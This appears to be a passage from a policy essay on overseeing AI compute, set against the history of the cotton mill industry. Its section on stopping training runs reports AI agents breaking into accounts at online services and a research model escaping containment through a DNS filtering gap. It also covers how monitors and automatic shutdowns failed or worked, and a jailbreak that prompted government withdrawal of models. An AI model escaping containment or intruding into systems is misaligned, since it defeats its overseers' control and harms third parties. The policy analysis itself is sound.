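The main objection to closer inspection is that it could expose the technology it is meant to control. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and each official, expert or monitoring device with access to the weights adds another way for them to leak. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the number and location of chips, could reveal strategic secrets. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it supported the rules.

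One reply is that inspectors can collect less information. Heim and colleagues rely mainly on information that cloud companies already have, and a power meter does not record a developer's code or data. These methods can help inspectors learn the type and amount of computing, but not what a model is able to do. The evidence that could show a model's abilities is also the most valuable to a thief.

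Confidential computing is meant to let an evaluator test a model without getting a copy of it or revealing the test to the developer. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and both agree on the program that will combine them. A protected part of the chip runs the program and releases only the result. The latest chips can already do some of this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would withstand every attack by a state. The Board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival governments would build and guard together.

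Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to operators that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so most companies would have nothing to disclose. Concentrated ownership makes this easier because a regulator can leave out thousands of small users and still cover most of the compute. But the remaining companies have the most valuable secrets, and an inspectorate that held information from all of them would be an attractive target.

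The EU relies partly on legal duties. Its independent experts must commit to keeping information confidential and maintaining security protocols, and a developer can object to an expert who has ties to a competitor. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. This prevents the developer from learning the tests and preparing for them, but it also leaves less evidence for tracing a leak, so the developer has to trust the Commission's own security.

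## Can a training run be stopped at the site, and who holds that power?

An inspector who found an unlawful training run would still need a way to stop it. Someone could cut the building's power or lock the developer out, the developer could halt the job in software, or a government could order the developer to stop. In 2026, without needing to visit a data centre, OpenAI halted its own training and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

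| Point of control | Who can use it | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Its operator, its power supplier, or anyone who can damage it | Everything that depends on the equipment | Copies of the model stored elsewhere |
| The developer's software | The developer's staff or an automatic monitor | One job or all of them, at every connected site | Working chips, free for other jobs |
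| The company's legal duties | A government with authority over the company | Whatever the order covers | Copies that other people hold |

### Cutting the power

AI chips need electricity and cooling, and much of the equipment that supplies them is outdoors. Disabling some of the chillers can shut down a whole data centre, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (in Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). An operator could do the same with a switch. A utility might find it harder to stop a site by cutting the power, because large sites have backup generators and some have their own gas turbines.

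Switching off a whole site is a crude way to stop one run. If a run used a tenth of the chips at Colossus 2, cutting the power would also stop work on the other nine-tenths, including other companies' work. The owner of the chips can instead disconnect a single customer. At Stargate Abilene, for example, Oracle could shut OpenAI out, even if doing so breached their contract.

An unfinished model survives when its chips are stopped, because developers regularly save a copy, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a failure. A model of 2 terabytes takes 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link. A checkpoint can be several times larger, because it includes data that the training method needs, but sending it would still take only minutes. The developer could then continue on any suitable chips it could find. Many places could host a run that needed 30,000 chips, but few could host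 one that needed a million.

Splitting a training run between sites also weakens the power to stop it at any one of them. In conventional training, losing one site holds up all the others until the developer reorganises the work. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining groups of chips can carry on, so a regulator would have to switch off every site to stop the run.

### The boiler plugs of 1842

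A steam mill was easy to stop because every machine depended on the engine. In August 1842, during a trade depression, cotton workers around Ashton and Stalybridge, east of Manchester, went on strike against wage cuts. Crowds marched from town to town, calling other workers out on strike and pulling the plugs from mill boilers. The water drained out, the engine lost steam and the machines on every floor stopped. The mill could not restart until someone had replaced the plug, refilled the boiler and relit the fire.

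The strikes spread across Lancashire and into Yorkshire and the Staffordshire Potteries. Many strikers also demanded the People's Charter, a programme of political reform that included votes for all men. The government sent troops, and soldiers in Preston shot several people dead. Most strikers were back at work by the end of September.

The crowds had no legal authority and did not need to know what a mill was spinning or for whom. Where several firms rented rooms in one mill, pulling a single plug stopped them all. Short distances also helped, since a crowd could walk the six miles or so between Ashton and the centre of Manchester in a morning. Strikers could also stop a water mill by opening a sluice, but to reach many of them they would have had to walk up one valley after another.

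But pulling a plug did little lasting damage. The strikers could keep a mill shut mainly because it also needed hundreds of workers to run it, and they were out in the street.

### Thirty-six people and a gigawatt

Diana estimates a staff of dozens or low hundreds, so a campus that cost $25 billion might have about as many workers as an average cotton mill did in 1838. If it employs 150 people for 40 hours a week each, and their shifts are spread evenly over the week's 168 hours, about 36 people are on site at any time, each looking after nearly $700 million of buildings and equipment.

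If those people went on strike, the chips would keep running, whereas a mill stopped the same day its spinners walked out. A week without repairs would disable only about 2 per cent of the chips, at the rate of one failure per chip per year that Google assumed in its simulation. A conventional training run needs its chips to work together, so it might stall sooner than that figure suggests, but the developer could restart it without the broken ones.

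A data centre's small workforce therefore removes a check that mill owners could not escape, and leaves a regulator with fewer witnesses. But it also means fewer people could sabotage the equipment or help a thief reach the model's weights. A refusal to work could still stop a training run, but it would have to come from the developer's own researchers and engineers.

### OpenAI's automatic stop

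OpenAI had paused some of its training once before September. In July its AI agents broke into accounts at four online services, in an incident known as the Hugging Face attack, named after the company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI announced in August that it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also decided that monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff had to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

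On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, about two hours longer than the August procedure would have allowed for an uncleared alarm.

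OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it could validate and further test its fixes. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

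In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down, so a fault like September's should end a job instead of prolonging it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that jobs stop automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

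The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time before it. In September the faster system could have saved most of the two and a half hours, but none of the 18 minutes before someone acknowledged the alert. The system also works by stopping what a model writes or does. That would halt reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's attempts. Pre-training produces no such output, so a company would need other controls to stop it.

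The company holds all of this power. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Several developers have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, and wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It did not say that anyone outside the company should have to accept the documents.

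### A letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. As the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

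The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

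Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these rules the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Applying them to the use of an AI model was new, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that it raised doubts about whether the law covers this. A model's weights fit the definition of technology fairly well, but customers send requests and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

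In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 1 July both models were available to their usual users again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to give officials its future models to test before release. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release 12 days later, without any formal order.

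The June letter removed two finished models from use but did not stop a training run. A similar order could disrupt one by barring foreign researchers from the model they were working on. The letter worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. If the company had published them, anyone with a copy and enough chips could have kept running the models.

Some members of Congress want a more explicit power. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to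 Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. That may not be enough to deter a large developer. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for computing, or about $41 million a day, so a large developer could afford the fine for some time, much as the Ashworths could afford theirs.

### Did the number of sites matter?

The number of sites seems to have made no difference in either case. OpenAI rents chips from several companies at several sites, and its staff could pause work at all of them remotely. Commerce did not need to know which buildings were running Fable 5.

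The number of companies mattered more. Commerce could remove two of the world's most capable models by writing to one firm. If fifty firms had been selling equally capable models, its job would have been harder because it would have had to assess and write to each one, but it still would not have needed to visit their data centres.

Large sites would matter if a developer ignored an order to stop a run or concealed one. Officials would then have to go to the owner of the chips or the supplier of the power, and they would have few places to look for a run that needed a gigawatt. Physical control is more useful as a last resort than as the normal way to stop a run, and it works best against the largest runs.

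### When the government decides

A power that one official can use by sending a letter is easy to misuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one political party early access to a new model before an election. A president could also hold back one company's release while approving a release from a competitor he had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the treatment of Anthropic was already uneven. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

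American AI companies may also lose business. An unnamed industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The source stood to gain from less regulation, but a hospital or bank abroad that lost access to Fable 5 overnight would have had good reason to look for another supplier.

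One option is to keep the power but limit it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants such orders to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule them. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

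Parliament made a similar change in 1844, when it moved the power to convict from factory inspectors to magistrates. That protected owners from a biased inspector, but many of the magistrates owned mills. A second decision-maker is a useful check only if it is independent of both the inspectors and the businesses they inspect.

### When a few companies decide

The owners of compute can influence decisions about their customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the June letter. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier, may simply have found a serious flaw and reported it, as a regulator would want. But the episode shows how much a supplier can know about a customer's product, and SpaceXAI, which also rents chips to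 Anthropic, competes with it directly.

Developers limit this dependence by renting from several suppliers. A supplier that cut off a large customer would lose the rent and might deter future customers. These protections are weaker when chips are scarce, because the supplier can quickly find another tenant while the developer may wait months for another site.

A developer that can stop its own training runs faces a different pressure, because its competitors may not stop. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. With so few leading developers, a joint pause should be easier to arrange than an agreement among the hundreds of cotton firms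 in Lancashire, but it may be illegal. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call from Amodei to slow development. A government order covering every developer would avoid that difficulty but bring back the risks of government control.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Reuters, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026; Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and further damage from the water used to fight fires (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press, 2026). Banking, payment and delivery services in the region suffered outages. Drone activity disrupted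 Amazon's service in Bahrain again later that month (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to reveal the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, and several news organisations reported that it ran Anthropic's Claude on it during the war. Fences, guards and cameras protect data centres against intruders but not drones. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, suggested that sites in the Gulf might need missile defence.

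The damage stayed local because Amazon had spread its services out. It divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of each other, so that other data centres can take over if one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that losing a single data centre would matter little to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

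A large training campus has less of this protection. A bank can move its website to another region in hours, but a developer that lost half a million chips would need to find half a million others. The five largest sites hold only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the world as a whole is less exposed than the size of the campuses suggests. The loss could be severe for a single developer such as SpaceXAI, which has much of its computing at two sites in Memphis.

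Developers could reduce the danger by splitting runs across smaller sites and storing checkpoints elsewhere, but that would also make the runs harder for a regulator to find and stop. Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity from the rows of chillers visible in a satellite image, and someone choosing a target could do the same.

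## Why did cotton manufacture spread to new regions?

Mills outside Britain gained ground mainly where wages were low enough to outweigh each worker's lower output. This was true of the American South, India and Japan, but not of most of continental Europe. Longer working hours also helped, especially in Japan. Effective rules on hours came only after much of the industry had spread.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

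For decades the British government tried to keep the industry at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists Acts passed between 1695 and 1786 that restricted the export of textile technology. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and manufacturers could not freely export textile machinery until 1843. The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips with a similar aim.

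The bans failed to keep the knowledge in Britain. Two Rhode Island merchants, Moses Brown and his partner Almy, had failed to get plans of Arkwright's machines before Samuel Slater landed in New York in November 1789. Chest of Books' *Cotton Manufacture* says he was 21 and had worked in Derbyshire cotton mills for about seven years. He later built the machines in Rhode Island from memory.

Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, dates the first modern spinning mill in Britain to 1771 and the first in France to 1778. The Ruhr had one by 1784, the United States by 1791 and Russia by 1793. About 2,000 British artisans had moved to the Continent by 1825, most of them illegally.

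Customs officers were no more successful at stopping machines from leaving Britain. According to Hansard, the Earl of Dalhousie told the House of Lords in August 1843 that exporters shipped machines in separate pieces, each of which was legal to export by itself. One witness had boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle that way. The Treasury was also licensing exports of most of the machines on the banned list. Dalhousie was arguing for repeal of the ban, but Jeremy, using the Board of Trade's records, also concludes that the policy became impossible to enforce.

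Machine makers wanted to sell abroad. In 1841 an MP presented a petition for free export of machinery with 1,960 signatures from Manchester and Salford (Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*). The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repealing the export ban, thought it could work if machine makers had to tell officials who was buying each machine. Parliament repealed the ban without trying this requirement.

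The bans may still have slowed foreign mills by making machinery more expensive. Dalhousie said American machines cost 50 or 60 per cent more than British ones. Some historians suggest the ban held back France in particular. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, doubts this, because people evaded the ban and because New England, which faced the same ban, adopted some new machines before Lancashire did. Manufacturers from Alsace who toured English factories in 1833 reported that they "saw nothing particularly interesting".

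After 1843, Lancashire's machine makers sold machinery to its foreign competitors. Saxonhouse and Wright studied the records of British firms that supplied nearly 90 per cent of world trade in cotton-spinning machinery (*National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*, 2010). British staff often went with the machines, and 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British in 1895.

### The South, India and Japan

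The American figures show the change most clearly. NBER's *Cotton Spindles in Place at the End of the Crop Year* counts spindles in the states that did not grow cotton, mostly in New England. Subtracting that count from the national totals in FRED's *Cotton Spindles in Place at End of Crop Year* gives the number in the South.

| Millions of spindles | 1913 | 1923 | 1928 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
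| States that did not grow cotton | 19.6 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 10.8 |
| Cotton-growing states | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The South took the lead in 1928. Between 1923 and 1935 it gained 2.9 million spindles, while the other states lost 10.2 million. Most of the Northern loss therefore came from mills closing or shrinking with no matching growth in the South.

A British trading firm shipped a steam-powered cotton mill to Calcutta as early as 1817. India's cotton industry grew slowly at first, then by 5.1 per cent a year between 1890 and 1910, reaching 2.7 times its 1890 size. Japan's grew by 9.6 per cent a year over the same period, reaching more than six times its 1890 size. Choi, in *Reconsidering the Innovations in the Meiji Cotton Spinners' Growth Strategy*, describes cotton spinning as Japan's most competitive industry from the early 1890s.

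Lancashire's cotton industry was still growing too, by about a fifth over those twenty years. In 1911 Britain had 40 per cent of the world's cotton spindles and 81 per cent of net exports of yarn and cloth. Britain's industry declined after the First World War, and in 1933 Japan overtook it as the largest exporter of cotton cloth.

### Why low wages were not enough

Employers abroad had paid lower wages than Lancashire employers for a century. In the 1830s hourly wages in Alsace were about 37 per cent of Manchester's, and in Prussia they were below 25 per cent. By 1910 an Indian mill worker earned 78 cents for a 55-hour week and an English mill worker earned $5.

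Clark calculates that if wages and other input prices had been all that mattered, a million dollars invested in Lancashire at an 8 per cent return would have grown to $4.66 million in twenty years, while the same sum invested in India, where mills also ran for longer, would have grown to about $67 million. Indian mills actually earned far less than this.

His explanation is that workers in low-wage countries looked after far fewer machines. He counts spindles and looms together in "loom-equivalents", which weight each machine by the number of workers it needed in Britain. The labour cost of the same amount of work is then:

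labour cost = local wage × English machines per worker ÷ local machines per worker

For India this gives $0.78 × 2.04 ÷ 0.50 = $3.18. The Indian wage was 84 per cent below the English one, but the labour cost was only 36 per cent lower.

| About 1910 | Weekly wage | Machines per worker | Labour cost for the same work | Manufacturing cost (England = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 | 1.25 |
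| American South | $6.50 | 2.65 | $5.00 | 1.12 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 | 1.28 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 | 0.91 |

The last column leaves out the cost of raw cotton and any saving from running the machines for longer than English mills did. German wages were a quarter lower than English ones, but German labour cost more for the same work. Of the countries whose total costs Clark could work out, only India and China could make cloth more cheaply than England on this basis, and Japan came close.

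Clark finds no sign that low-wage mills got more output per machine than British mills in 1910. This counts against the idea that workers tended so few machines because employers with cheap labour hired extra people to get more from each one, which is one of several explanations Clark tests. Even a 15 per cent gain in output per machine would explain only about a seventh of the extra workers in China.

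Inexperience does not explain much either. The Southern industry grew about as fast as Japan's and hired farm families who had never worked in a factory, yet its workers tended five times as many machines as Japanese workers did. Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians were also capable of tending more machines than mill workers did in their home countries. They made up 27.8 per cent of the workforce in Northern American mills, where each worker tended three to six times as many.

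Clark concludes that something in the local environment limited how much work people did, but says he cannot tell from his sources what it was. The limit was partly the workers' own choice. Workers in one Bombay mill told a visitor that taking on more machines would be unfair when so many men needed jobs, and in 1928 an attempt to give Bombay workers more machines led to a major strike. Their refusal was understandable, since a spinner who minded twice as many spindles might put a neighbour out of work.

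Saxonhouse and Wright find that productivity differed more between countries with the mule than with the ring frame, a newer spinning machine that needed less skill. But even on ring frames, a British worker looked after 625 spindles, compared with 190 for a Japanese worker.

### When Southern labour became cheap

Southern mills had the same difficulty before they began to catch up. In *Cheap Labor and Southern Textiles before 1880*, Wright (1979) asks why the region made no sustained progress until about 1875 despite its apparently low wages. He argues that its labour was not really cheap for most of that time, because the real cost of labour depends on the quality of the workers an employer can attract at a given wage and how far away it can recruit.

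By 1910 Southern wages were 26 per cent below New England's, while Southern workers tended only 11 per cent fewer machines. Labour for the same work therefore cost 17 per cent less. *Cheap Labor and Southern Textiles, 1880–1930* (Wright, 1981) attributes the South's later success to growing capital and a maturing workforce. The two regions made different qualities of cloth, so how fast the South caught up also depended on how fast demand grew.

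Japanese mills employed mostly girls who left when they married. Employers fed many of them and housed them in dormitories at the mill, much as the owners of remote British water mills had housed their workers. Japanese owners bought British machines, but Braguinsky and Hounshell think earlier historians exaggerated how easily the best methods spread between Japanese firms. They give more weight to competition, which moved mills and machines from one firm to another.

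### Coal, electricity and raw cotton

Power was too small a cost by 1910 to explain where the industry grew. Coal made up 3.4 per cent of the cost of turning cotton into cloth in England. Coal was about twice as expensive in India, which would have raised that cost by another 3.4 per cent. In Clark's figures, mills in New England and the South paid the same price for coal.

Electric transmission let Southern owners build further from rivers and coal supplies. NCpedia dates this change to the early twentieth century and says the need for new machinery slowed it. But Southern cotton manufacture had already been growing by more than 9 per cent a year since 1890, so electricity probably affected where in the South owners built more than whether they chose the South over the North. The first dynamo in a Southern mill, which Thomas Edison installed in North Carolina in 1884, powered lamps so that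 people could work later.

Although raw cotton made up about two-thirds of the cost of cloth, mills gained little from being close to the fields because cotton was cheap to ship. New England mills paid only about $0.0015 a pound less than Lancashire mills to get American cotton, a saving of roughly 1 per cent of the cost of manufacturing a pound of cloth. Japan's cotton industry relied on imported cotton and grew much faster than India's, which had a domestic supply.

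Nearby customers probably helped more in Asia. Hand-loom weavers in India and China bought large amounts of coarse yarn, and hand looms could use weaker thread than power looms. So mills there could sell yarn made from cheap, short-fibred local cotton before they had the skill to compete with Lancashire's finest yarn.

### Tariffs

Tariffs help to explain where cotton mills survived, but they explain little of the growth in these three regions. American tariffs protected both the South and New England from Lancashire, whose costs were lower, but gave the South no advantage over New England when selling within the United States.

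The British authorities in India deliberately avoided protecting local mills. From 1896 they taxed Indian mill cloth at 3.5 per cent, the same rate as the duty on imported cloth. Treaties with the Western powers limited Japan's import duties until 1911, long after its spinning industry had begun exporting.

Protection mattered more in Europe. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* compares parts of the French Empire that the Napoleonic Wars cut off from British trade to different degrees, and finds that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and that the difference lasted. Tariffs could also hinder a new industry. Russia charged a duty of about 45 per cent on English machinery, and a finished mill there cost 63 per cent more than in England.

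### New mills and old water wheels

A region with little water power could have an advantage once steam improved, because fewer of its mill owners had already paid for dams and wheels. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on American flour and lumber mills. They transcribed census records from 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880 and matched mills from one census to the next by name and place. The resulting dataset has 80,000 records from 689 counties.

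They estimated each county's water power from how much water its rivers carried and how far they fell. They compared counties whose water power differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, allowing for differences in coal, transport and terrain. In 1850 steam's share of mills was already 8.9 percentage points higher in the counties with less water power. Over the next ten years it rose by 6.8 points more there than in the other counties, and the number of mills grew by 22 per cent more.

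Most of this change came from new mills. At the start of the period, about 29 per cent of new mills used steam, while only 8 per cent of existing water mills had switched to it. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost an owner about two months' revenue, and that about 90 per cent of this was money already spent on equipment that was hard to resell.

The problem persisted as old mills closed. Only 2 per cent of the mills at work in 1880 had existed in 1850, but small new mills kept opening with water wheels because a steam engine was expensive to run at a small scale. If such a mill did well, its owner had to abandon a working wheel to switch to steam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in".

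Flour and lumber mills sold mainly to people nearby, so almost every county needed some. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues' 2024 version of *Gaining Steam* points out that textile mills, by contrast, were concentrated in a few places and sold over long distances. The study therefore cannot show that scarce water power drew cotton to the South. But it is consistent with the spindle figures, which show that the South's industry grew by building new mills while many older Northern ones closed.

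### How much did longer hours help?

In 1874, Massachusetts limited the work of women and children in factories to 60 hours a week. Employers escaped conviction by arguing that they had not broken the law "wilfully", and legislators removed that word in 1879. The limit fell to 58 hours in 1892. Mills could not run without women and children, so the men's hours fell too.

Southern states regulated factory work later and less strictly. In 1903 North Carolina barred children under 12 from factories and limited workers under 18 to 66 hours a week, but it appointed no inspectors. The 1900 census had found that about a quarter of Southern cotton-mill workers were under 16, compared with less than a tenth in New England.

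In 1894, Alabama repealed its 1887 limit on children's factory hours to attract a mill that a Massachusetts company was planning to build there. Edgar Gardner Murphy, an Alabama clergyman who campaigned against child labour, blamed the company for the repeal.

Longer hours lower costs because the same buildings and machines produce more in a year. Clark's figures allow a rough estimate of the savings.

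| About 1910 | Hours a mill ran per year | Cost at English hours | Saving from longer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2,775 | 1.00 | none |
| New England | 3,000 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| American South | 3,450 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| India | 3,744 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Japan | 6,526 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

At equal hours, Southern costs were lower than New England's by 13 per cent of English costs. The South's longer hours widened the gap to 15 per cent, so they were a small part of its advantage in 1910. The effect of child labour is harder to separate, because Clark's average wages include children's pay. A stricter age limit would also have removed some of the wage gap.

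Hours probably mattered more in the 1920s. Massachusetts had barred women from working in textile mills after six in the evening since 1907, and in 1919 it cut the working week to 48 hours. Many Southern mills began running a second shift through the night. If a Massachusetts mill ran 2,500 hours a year and a Southern one 5,700, then by Clark's method and at his 1910 prices, the Southern mill would save about 0.12 from its longer hours. That is nearly as much as the gap of 0.13 at equal hours.

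That calculation does not prove that the Massachusetts law closed the Northern mills. Using simulations, Wright attributes the American industry's slump, which began in the 1920s, to a rise in real wages in both regions. But an owner whose machines stood idle every night was less able to absorb higher wages than one whose machines kept running.

Japan's cost advantage depended on night shifts, which made its cotton manufacturing about 10 per cent cheaper than England's. Without them, it would have cost slightly more. Japan's Factory Act of 1911 banned night work for women and children, but it took effect only in 1916 and gave mills with two shifts another 15 years to comply. Parliament later shortened the delay, and the ban took effect in the cotton mills in July 1929.

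Japanese exports nevertheless overtook Britain's four years later. Mills could still run two shorter shifts between early morning and late evening, so their machines ran far longer each day than Lancashire's. A sharp fall in the yen after 1931 also made Japanese cloth cheaper abroad. By then the industry no longer depended on night work, although it had had that advantage while it was growing.

### Federal law in the United States

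A state that tightened its own rules risked losing business to its neighbours, so reformers turned to Congress. The Keating–Owen Act of 1916 banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14, or that employed 14- and 15-year-olds at night or for more than eight hours a day. It took effect in September 1917.

Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to block the federal child labour law. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could not use its power over trade to control how factories made goods. Congress then put a 10 per cent tax on the profits of companies that employed children, and the Court struck that down in 1922.

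For the next decade federal officials could study the mills but not regulate their hours. The Women's Bureau (1933), for example, surveyed the hours and earnings of about two-thirds of the women in cotton manufacturing in South Carolina, Maine and Texas.

In July 1933, during the Depression, the industry accepted a national code under a new recovery law. The code set a 40-hour week, a minimum age of 16 and minimum wages that were slightly lower in the South. It also limited machines to two shifts. Many mill owners supported the code because they thought the industry was producing too much. The Supreme Court overturned the recovery law in 1935.

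The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 brought lasting federal rules. It set a minimum wage, required extra pay for overtime and restricted child labour. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1941 and overruled *Hammer*. By 1938 the states that did not grow cotton had 7.6 million spindles, down from 21 million in 1923.

### Labour conventions from 1906 and 1919

No court or parliament had authority over both Lancashire and Osaka. But Britain governed India, and Lancashire mill owners pressed for laws there similar to the Factory Acts their predecessors had fought at home. Their motives were mixed at best, since shorter hours in Bombay would help their own sales. The first Indian Factories Act, in 1881, banned children under seven from factories and limited those under 12 to nine hours a day.

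Independent countries could set common labour rules only by agreement. In 1906 fourteen European states signed a convention at Bern that banned night work for women in industry. Neither Japan nor the United States signed, so the ban did not apply to mills in Japan or the American South, where the industry was growing much faster than in Europe.

The peace settlement of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and workers all have votes. Its first conference adopted conventions on working hours, women's night work and the minimum age for factory work. It generally limited work to eight hours a day and 48 a week but, to bring in poorer countries, allowed 57 hours a week in most Japanese industries and 60 in Indian factories.

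The ILO had no inspectors of its own to send into mills. Its conventions bound only the countries that ratified them, and those countries' governments had to enforce them and report on their own progress. India ratified the hours convention in 1921, but Britain and Japan never did.

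## Will AI compute spread as cotton did?

Cotton mills eventually spread to places that no single government could inspect. AI compute could spread in three ways. American companies could build large sites abroad, under other governments' laws. New owners, including governments, could buy their own chips, and an agreement on oversight would then need their consent too. Or developers could learn to train capable models with far less compute, so that oversight would have to cover many small sites as well as a few large ones.

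Cotton manufacturing spread mainly through new owners, such as the mill firms of Bombay and Osaka, who bought British machines. In AI, American companies are already using sites abroad, while new owners face export controls and very high costs. It is harder for a regulator to stop training from getting cheaper than to stop companies from using foreign sites or new owners from entering.

### Texas, Johor and Abu Dhabi

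Most of the largest sites are still in the United States. Of the 99 in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Many new sites are near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and South. A developer that chooses Texas over Virginia faces different state and county rules, but the federal government has the same authority in both.

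Four foreign projects stand out in the list that Epoch AI published in June 2026:

| Site | Owner | User | H100e in June 2026 | Forecast H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Not named | Not named | 280,000 | 490,000 in October 2026 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | Not named | 84,000 | No later figure |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI | None | 250,000 in December 2026, 2 million in January 2028 |
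| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 |

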